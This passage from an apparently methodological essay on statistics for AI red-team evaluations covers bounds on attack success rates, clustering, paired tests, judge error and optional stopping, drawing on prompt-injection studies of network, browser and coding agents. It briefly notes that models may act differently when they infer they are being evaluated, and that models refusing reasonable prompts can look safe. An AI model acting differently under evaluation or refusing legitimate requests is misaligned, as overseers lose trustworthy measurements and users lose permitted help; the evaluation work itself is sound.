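Miller's remedy for clustering, borrowed from the social sciences, has the same weakness. The clustered standard error starts from the usual one and adds a term for each pair of results in the same cluster:

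SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different attempts that share a prompt. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and each product is zero. The clustered standard error is then also zero, no matter how many prompts the test uses.

Miller also advises averaging the repeated answers to each question before computing a standard error, because pooling all the answers would treat them as independent. This works when results vary, but if all 20 averages are zero, the standard error is still zero.

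### Borrowing ρ from the baseline

The baseline model has successes, so an analyst can estimate ρ from its results and apply it to the other model. In Anthropic's September browser test of Claude Fable 5.1, the 29 successes without safeguards fell in 10 of 110 environments. ρ is between about 0.19 and 0.69, depending on how the successes were divided among those 10 environments. With ten attempts per environment, the 1,100 attempts with safeguards are equivalent to roughly 150 to 400 independent attempts. The upper bound on the success rate with safeguards is between 0.7% and 1.9%, compared with 0.27% if all the attempts were independent.

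This approach assumes that the two arms have the same ρ, but safety training can easily change ρ. Suppose again that half the prompts succeed against the baseline 40% of the time and the rest never do, so that ρ is 0.25. If training cuts every prompt's rate tenfold, ρ falls to 0.02. If training blocks all but one prompt in 50 and leaves that one at 40%, ρ rises to about 0.4. With 50 samples on each of 20 prompts, the effective sample size would be about 500 in the first case and 49 in the second. Safety training could realistically block most attacks completely but miss a few, so a ρ taken from the baseline may be too low.

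### Counting prompts

The analyst can avoid ρ by counting each prompt once. If no attack succeeds on any of the 20 prompts, the bound is 13.9%. This bound holds for any ρ, because the chance that all 50 attempts on a prompt fail is never higher than the chance that a single attempt fails.

The repeats still strengthen the claim. With one attempt per prompt, 13.9% is the upper bound on the chance that a new prompt succeeds on a single try. With 50 attempts per prompt, it is the upper bound on the chance that a new prompt succeeds at least once in 50 tries, which matters more if attackers can keep trying. Testers need more prompts to lower the bound.

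Repeats are useful only if the model's output varies. Many evaluations set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero to make results reproducible. Repeating a prompt then gives the same answer, and ρ is 1. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions, which triples in one of Miller's examples. A red-team test at temperature zero could miss an attack that succeeds one time in ten at the temperature users get.

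### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model gives each prompt its own success rate and treats those rates as draws from a shared distribution. Bowyer and colleagues provide code for one such model. The overall rate θ has a uniform prior, and each prompt's rate has a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). Here ρ equals 1/(1 + d), so a large d means similar success rates across prompts and little clustering. The prior for d is a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 1, which has a mean of 1.

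That prior assumes strong clustering, with a median ρ of 0.59 and only a 10% chance that ρ is below 0.3. Data with plenty of successes and failures can correct this assumption. But 1,000 failures and no successes on 20 prompts raise the median of ρ to about 0.76, because strong clustering makes an unbroken run of failures more probable.

With these priors, the 95% upper bound on θ is just under 8%. Fixing ρ at 0.3 in the same model lowers it to 1.9%. Both analyses use the same attempts, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the assumption about ρ. Anyone who reports a hierarchical bound for an arm with no successes should therefore state the priors on both the clustering and the rate.

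The printed code also needs more random draws to give a stable upper limit. It weights 10,000 draws from the prior by how well they fit the data, but most fit 1,000 failures very badly, so the weighted sample is equivalent to only about 340 independent draws.

### Simulations with clustered questions

Bowyer and colleagues tested Miller's proposal on simulated clustered data. They used the same procedure as in their single-model experiment, except that they drew a separate rate for each cluster of questions from the hierarchical model. They compared the textbook interval, Miller's clustered version, the bootstrap, several intervals that do not adjust for clustering, and the Bayesian interval from the hierarchical model.

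Miller's clustered intervals and the textbook intervals both contained the true rate too rarely in small datasets. Only the hierarchical model's intervals had close to nominal coverage at every dataset size. Miller's formula needs many clusters, so this result is not evidence against using it in large evaluations such as DROP, which has hundreds of passages.

As in the single-model experiment, the simulated data came from the hierarchical model's own priors. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the clustered experiment with overall rates centred near 17%, 50% and 83%, and with rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. The model still did well. But the prior on the clustering is the assumption that matters most when no attack succeeds, and these variants did not test what happens when it is wrong, because they changed the overall rate but not the distribution of d.

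For a published safety claim, the number of prompts is the best default sample size because it requires no assumption about ρ. Bounds from a borrowed ρ or a hierarchical model are useful additions, especially when the analyst reports them for several values of ρ.

### McNemar's test for shared prompts

Testers often send the same prompts to both models, which links the two arms. In the invented example, suppose that each of 20 prompts went once to the baseline and once to the safety-trained model. The 40 results then form 20 pairs:

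| | Safety-trained model broken | Safety-trained model not broken |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline broken | 0 | 4 |
| Baseline not broken | 0 | 16 |

Only the discordant pairs, in which a prompt succeeded on one model and failed on the other, help show which model is safer. The 16 prompts that failed on both models don't, and neither would a prompt that succeeded on both. If the models are equally vulnerable, the success in a discordant pair is equally likely to be on either model. McNemar's exact test computes its p-value from this fact alone.

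With k discordant pairs, the chance that all of them count against the baseline is 2^(−k). Allowing for the opposite result doubles this, so the two-sided p-value is 2 · 2^(−k). In the example, k is 4, so the p-value is 0.125.

When no attack breaks the safety-trained model, every success on the baseline creates a discordant pair. The paired test's p-value therefore depends only on the number of prompts that broke the baseline, not on how many failed on both models. It equals the value that Fisher's test approaches when both models receive the same large number of attempts, so reaching the 5% level takes six such prompts. With four baseline successes in 20 attempts per model, Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of 0.106, slightly smaller than the paired test's 0.125.

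### When pairing helps

Miller recommends paired comparisons because they reduce the variance of the difference when the same questions tend to be hard for both models. The reduction is proportional to the covariance between the models' scores. If no attack on one model succeeds, its scores are all zero, so their covariance with the baseline's scores is also zero. The paired standard error of the difference then equals the baseline's standard error, and pairing adds no precision.

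Pairing improves precision when some prompts break both models. Suppose 16 of 20 prompts break the baseline, and 10 of those 16, but no others, break the safety-trained model. The six discordant pairs all go in the same direction, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.031. Fisher's test on 16 of 20 against 10 of 20 gives 0.096, because it does not account for the ten shared successes coming from the same easy prompts.

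Even with no successes on one side, shared prompts are worth using. They rule out the explanation that the baseline simply received easier attacks.

Repeated samples can also strengthen a paired test by giving the baseline more chances to fail on each prompt. With 50 samples per prompt on each model, the analyst can compare the models prompt by prompt and count the prompts on which each had fewer successful attacks. If 12 of the 20 prompts break the baseline at least once and none breaks the safety-trained model, the p-value is 2 · 2^(−12), or 0.0005. The test still counts each prompt once, so the repeats do not inflate the evidence.

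Bowyer and colleagues recommend estimating the size of a paired difference with a Bayesian interval that accounts for the correlation between the two models' results. In their simulations, every non-Bayesian method had coverage far below its nominal level in small samples. They also consider it reasonable to use a simpler Bayesian interval that ignores the pairing.

### How many scenarios lie behind 240 runs

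*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested whether malicious text in support tickets, logs and chat messages can make a model take unsafe actions on a computer network. It compared several defences, including prompt-only safety, which adds instructions telling the model not to trust such text, and a policy gate, which is ordinary code that checks a separate approval record before it lets the model change the network.

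With prompt-only safety, 61 of 238 completed attack runs ended in an unsafe action, compared with none of 240 with the policy gate. Shayoni and colleagues report a Wilson upper limit of 1.58% for the gate's unsafe-action rate. They compare the two conditions using McNemar's test, and all 61 discordant pairs favour the gate (p < 0.001).

The 240 runs consist of 80 attack scenarios, each run once on three models at temperature zero. If the three models' results for a scenario were perfectly correlated, the sample would contain only 80 independent results, and the Wilson limit would be 4.6%. The published success rates also show how the 61 pairs divide among the models:

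| Model | Unsafe with prompt-only safety | Unsafe with policy gate | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 9 × 10^(−16) |
| Mistral-7B | 7 of 78 | 0 of 80 | 0.016 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 0.25 |

The Qwen runs alone, with 80 different scenarios, establish the gate's advantage over prompt-only safety for Qwen without counting any scenario more than once. Llama was already hard to attack with prompt-only safety, and its three discordant pairs are too few to show an improvement.

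Another comparison in the paper depends much more on the repeats. A third defence, the static allowlist, blocks all configuration changes but lets the model read the network's layout. It had 12 unsafe runs and the gate had none, and Shayoni and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001. All 12 came from the only four scenarios that cover exposure of sensitive information, each of which failed on all three models. Counted by scenario, there are four discordant pairs, all favouring the gate, and the p-value is 0.125, the same as in the invented example.

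Those four scenarios differ because the gate checks requests to read sensitive information and the allowlist does not. This is visible in the code, and it is a better argument for the gate than any p-value. The same reasoning limits what the 0 of 240 can show. The gate blocks any network change without a matching approval record, and none of the attacks had one, so more attacks of that kind would also fail, whatever the model. No number of these runs can bound the remaining risk, which is that an attacker corrupts the approval records or that the records are wrong. Shayoni and colleagues say their claim assumes neither happens.

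### Paired tests across models and domains

In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test on a larger set of comparisons. Their method automatically searches for a harness suited to a given model and type of work. A harness is software around a model that controls what the model reads and which actions it may take. The team tested five models on 70 attack tasks in each of three domains (file systems, finance and telecommunications), and ran every task with and without the harness.

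These are five of the 15 comparisons. "Blocked" counts attacks that succeeded only without the harness, and "opened" counts attacks that succeeded only with it:

| Model and domain | Successes without harness | Successes with harness | Blocked | Opened | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, file systems | 7 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Sonnet 4.6, finance | 2 of 70 | 1 of 70 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
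| Sonnet 4.6, telecoms | 1 of 70 | 1 of 70 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| GLM-5, finance | 15 of 70 | 7 of 70 | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, telecoms | 51 of 70 | 1 of 70 | 50 | 0 | 2 × 10^(−15) |

The first row has the same pattern as the invented example, but with three more successes on the unprotected side, which reduces the p-value from 0.125 to 0.016. The upper limit on the protected rate is still 5.2%, since it depends only on the 70 failed attacks. In the telecoms result for Sonnet, one attack in 70 succeeded in each condition, but it was a different attack each time, which can't be seen from the totals.

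Li and colleagues also pool all 15 comparisons. The harnesses blocked 385 attacks that had succeeded without them and let through 11 that had failed, which gives a p-value of about 2 × 10^(−78). This p-value is too small because the calculation treats the 1,050 pairs as independent, when they come from 210 tasks, each repeated on five models. The evidence that the harnesses work doesn't depend on the pooled result, since the DeepSeek result in telecoms is very strong evidence on its own and uses each task only once.

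Every row of the table has a further source of clustering, because all 70 protected results in a row come from one harness. Another search for the same model and domain might produce a harness with a different success rate, and more attack tasks on the first harness would not show how different. Measuring this variation would require several independent searches, with each resulting harness counted as one unit. Li and colleagues note that their intervals and tests leave out the randomness of the search that produced each harness, and of the models and their providers.

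## Missed successes, chosen categories and untried attacks

The upper bound of 13.9% after 20 failed attempts assumes that all 20 really failed, that the tester did not pick this result because it showed no successes, and that the attacks could have broken an unsafe model. If any of these assumptions is false, a larger sample does not correct the bound.

### When the judge misses a success

Suppose the judge recognizes a share t of the true successes, called its sensitivity, and wrongly flags a share f of the true failures. If the true attack success rate is p, the expected observed rate, as Chouldechova and colleagues show, is

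t·p + f·(1 − p).

This is never less than t·p, so if none of 20 attempts is flagged, the upper bound on t·p is 13.9% and the upper bound on p is 13.9% divided by t. The bound on p is 17.4% if the judge catches 80% of successes and 27.8% if it catches half. False alarms cannot raise these bounds, because they only make a run with no flags less likely.

A single misclassified attack can also change the comparison between the models. If one of the 20 apparent failures on the safety-trained model was really a success, the score test's p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.15. If instead one of the baseline's four successes was really a failure, the p-value rises to 0.072.

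A model can show no successful attacks under one judge and many under another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Mei and colleagues (2024), who found that a judge that matched fixed phrases gave one attack method a success rate of 0% on every model, while another judge gave it up to 43%. They also cite Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), whose rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order of the two models, with 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

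### Estimating the judge's sensitivity

To estimate the judge's sensitivity, people have to find true successes without relying on the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a calibration set scored by both people and the judge. It estimates sensitivity as the share of human-labelled successes that the judge also flagged, and its final interval accounts for sampling error in both the test and calibration sets.

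The calibration error can be larger than the sampling error. Suppose a person rereads all 20 baseline transcripts and finds a fifth success that the judge missed. The judge's estimated sensitivity is then 4 of 5, or 80%, but the exact 95% interval extends down to 28.4%. An analyst who allows a 2.5% chance of error in each bound would divide 16.8%, the upper bound on the detected success rate, by 28.4% and get an upper bound of 59% for the safety-trained model. If the judge had caught 40 of 50 labelled successes, the same calculation would give 25%.

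The safety-trained model has no known successful attacks, so the estimate of the judge's sensitivity on that model is 0/0. An analyst could substitute the baseline's estimate, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing a calibration between models needs justification. It also recommends reporting the difference in judge quality between the models, which the analyst cannot compute when one model has no successes.

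A judge's errors can distort the comparison even if its overall accuracy is similar on both models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected observed rates are 46% and 60%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews evidence that judges become less reliable when the attacks or the responding models change, and that small changes in style can make them miss more harmful responses. Since safety training changes how a model writes, its responses to the rare successful attacks may well look different from the baseline's.

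With 20 attempts, it is best for people to read all 20 transcripts. With thousands, testers could mix in harmful responses written in the safety-trained model's style and count how many the judge flags. This would measure the judge's sensitivity only to the kinds of success that somebody thought to write.

### What evalstats can correct

Arawjo's evalstats package corrects for judge error with prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, this method takes the judge's average score over all attempts and subtracts the judge's average error on a random subset that people have also labelled. The resulting interval accounts for the uncertainty in that error.

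The correction matters even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. In one simulated setting with yes-or-no scores, their Cohen's κ was 0.81, conventionally called almost perfect agreement, but tests on the uncorrected scores still found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time.

The package needs at least 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends 30 for each model. It also needs at least 50 attempts, so it can't be used on the invented example. In a larger arm with no successes, if the judge and the people score every labelled attempt as a failure, the measured error and its variance are both zero, so the method treats the judge as perfect.

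Arawjo acknowledges that evalstats does not yet guard against this. The suggested workaround is to add two invented labelled attempts per model, one missed success and one false alarm. With 30 real labels, a plain normal interval then has an upper limit of about 9%, however many attempts the judge scored. That is close to the 9.5% bound from the 30 human labels alone, so the judge's scores add almost no information. This seems right, because nobody has yet shown that the judge can recognize a success on this model.

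### Choosing the clean category afterwards

Suppose testers try 20 attacks in each of ten harm categories, and the true success rate is 5% in all of them. Each category has a 36% chance of showing no successes, so on average three or four will show none, although they are no safer than the rest.

Reporting the ordinary bound for one of these categories is misleading. If the true success rate were 14% in all ten categories, a category named in advance would show no successful attacks in 5% of tests, but at least one of the ten would show none in about 40%.

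The Šidák correction, which evalstats uses for simultaneous intervals, makes the tolerance for each category stricter, so that the chance of any error across all m categories stays at 5%:

α′ = 1 − 0.95^(1/m).

For ten categories, α′ is 0.51%, and the upper bound after 20 attempts with no successes rises from 13.9% to 23.2%. Keeping the bound at 13.9% would take 36 attempts per category. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by ten, gives almost the same bound, 23.3%, and does not require the categories to be independent.

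P-values need a similar adjustment. If the smallest of ten p-values is 0.035, the Šidák-adjusted value is 1 − 0.965^10, or 0.30.

When an analyst compares several models with each other, evalstats can use Shaffer's procedure, which is less strict because the hypotheses are logically linked, unlike those for separate harm categories. If two of three models have different success rates, the third cannot match both, so at most one of the other two hypotheses of no difference can be true. The procedure therefore multiplies the smallest p-value by three and leaves the other two unchanged, except that it raises any adjusted p-value that would be smaller than the one before it to match that one.

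These corrections greatly reduce power in small samples. In a demonstration by Arawjo, comparing eight prompts for a classification task required 28 pairwise comparisons. The corrected analysis ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of random draws with 20 test items, but in 97% with 80 items.

Testers can avoid the correction by treating the first test as a screening round and running 20 new attempts in the category they picked. If they count only the new attempts, the ordinary bound applies. They can also name the category before testing. Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy.

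### Stopping at a clean run

A tester who continues until 20 attempts in a row have failed will eventually succeed, unless every attack works. At a true rate of p, this takes an average of

(1 − (1 − p)^20) / (p · (1 − p)^20)

attempts, which is 36 at a rate of 5%, 139 at 14% and 429 at 20%. Reporting the last 20 as "0 of 20" would hide all the earlier successes. A developer who tests one version of a model after another and reports only the first clean one has the same problem.

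Reporting every attempt prevents the concealment, but the usual bounds still assume that the tester fixed the stopping rule in advance. Methods based on e-values don't need that assumption. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that, by Markov's inequality, an e-value then has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares an e-value to a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Versions that update after every observation keep the 5% limit however often the tester looks at the results.

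For example, to test whether the true success rate is at least 10%, the gambler could start with a stake of 1 and bet that the rate is 2%. Each failed attack multiplies the stake by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. The stake passes 20 after 36 straight failures, or after 55 failures if one attack succeeds along the way.

| Successes | Attempts with a fixed plan | Attempts with this e-value |
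|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 36 |
| 1 | 46 | 56 |

The extra seven to ten attempts pay for the freedom to stop or continue at any point.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies e-values to audits in which the auditor can choose new cases based on earlier results. Analysts sometimes use Bayesian methods for the same flexibility, but *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that Bayes factors are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

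### Do the two rates measure the same thing?

Chouldechova and colleagues require that both true rates refer to the same kind of attempt, a condition they call conceptual coherence. Their second condition, measurement validity, is that the observed rates measure those true rates well. Judge error is a failure of validity. Coherence often fails because testers count successes differently.

Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for an established one. They generated 392 responses to each harmful request with their own method and scored the most promising, but scored a single response with the established method. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages measure different things.

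Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the study on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 tries rose as the output became more random. In a separate experiment, they sent 160 requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak and got a success rate of 83% when counting the best of 50 tries.

The same difference in counting could produce the whole gap between a baseline and a model with no recorded successes. Suppose every attempt on both models has a 1% chance of success. If testers try 20 prompts once each on one model, they will see no successes 82% of the time. If they try the same prompts 50 times each on the other model and count a prompt as broken after any success, they should expect to count about eight of the 20 as broken.

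The choice of prompts can also undermine validity. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from another study and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. With prompts like these, a baseline model looks unsafe because it answers reasonable questions, while a model that refuses them shows no successful attacks.

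If testers developed the attacks against the baseline and then replayed them on the safety-trained model, the lack of successes shows only that those attacks did not transfer. A fair comparison would give the attacker the same opportunity to adapt to each model, which sending identical prompts to both does not do.

Even a fair comparison is weak evidence about real use if its prompts are unrepresentative. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But most real queries are not attacks, so comparing the test prompts with real attacks would be more relevant. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would make this possible.

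### How much a clean result should change beliefs

An attack that would fail against any model provides no evidence of safety when it fails. Kaur expresses this with two probabilities: q1, the chance that a test procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q0, the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptably safe one. After n independent trials without a success, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

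[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n.

Suppose q0 is 1%. The value of 20 clean attempts then depends on q1:

| q1 | 20 clean attempts divide the odds by | Clean attempts needed to divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71 | 22 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 112 |
| 2% | 1.2 | 454 |
| 1% | 1 | no number is enough |

In Kaur's decision rule, a factor of 100 is appropriate if the odds start out even and deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

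The baseline's observed 20% may not apply as q1, because it was measured on a different model. Safety training might have taught the new model to refuse these particular attacks while leaving it vulnerable to others. If so, q1 would be low for these attacks, and their failure would be weak evidence that the model is safe. Kaur points out that even a q1 measured on a reference model known to be unsafe will be too high if the tested model behaves differently when it infers that it is being evaluated.

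The procedure also has to separate unsafe models from acceptable ones, which a high attack success rate doesn't guarantee. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 7.6. A single failure divides them by nine if the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last response.

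By the same arithmetic, a single success can count in a model's favor. One success in 520 prompts divides the odds of a 1% harm rate against a 0.5% rate by about seven, because a 1% rate would usually produce more successes. The same result multiplies the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate by 1.5.

### Near-zero rates with hand-written attacks

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested how well models that operate a web browser resist hand-written attacks. On multi-step tasks, none of the 140 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 combined succeeded. The published upper limit on the success rate, 2.6%, comes from a two-sided interval. A one-sided bound would be 2.1%.

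The count of successful attacks was 2 of 158 before a banking task was excluded. Both successes came from that task, whose correct answer had changed during the experiment. That is a good reason to exclude it, but doing so also reduced the number of successes to zero. With the two successes included, the two-sided upper limit is 4.5%. A careful report would give the limits with and without the exclusion, as Saban does for the counts.

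On simpler tasks, the test detected 17 successful attacks in 276 attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 and 19 in 276 on GPT-4o, both older models. These results are a partial positive control, since they show that the test can detect successes but not that the attacks would break an unsafe version of a newer model.

Saban warns that the hand-written attacks only approximate attacks from earlier papers, many of which used automated optimization and did not release the exact text. A 0% success rate for the approximations therefore does not imply 0% for the originals. An inexpensive automated attacker also failed in all 100 attempts, but it had only five tries for each combination of task and starting attack. Saban calls this result a ceiling in one place and a floor in another, but "floor" is more accurate because a stronger attacker could do better. The result also does not prove Saban's explanation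 that optimized wording accounts for the high success rates in earlier papers.

On coding tasks, hand-written attacks often worked against the same two models:

| Model | Browser tasks, both models together | Coding tasks, most successful attack | Coding tasks, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 140 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 140 | 79 of 100 | 227 of 340 |

Saban concludes that safety training has protected browser use much better than coding. The comparison is less controlled than the paper suggests, because the attacks differed and an automatic detector scored the browser tasks, while a language model scored the coding tasks. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 0 of 140 and 40 of 40.

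Of the three attacks tried against Sonnet on coding tasks, one succeeded in all 40 of its attempts and the other two failed in all 80 of theirs. A tester who had tried only those two would have reported 0 successes in 80 attempts, with an upper bound of 3.7% on the success rate.
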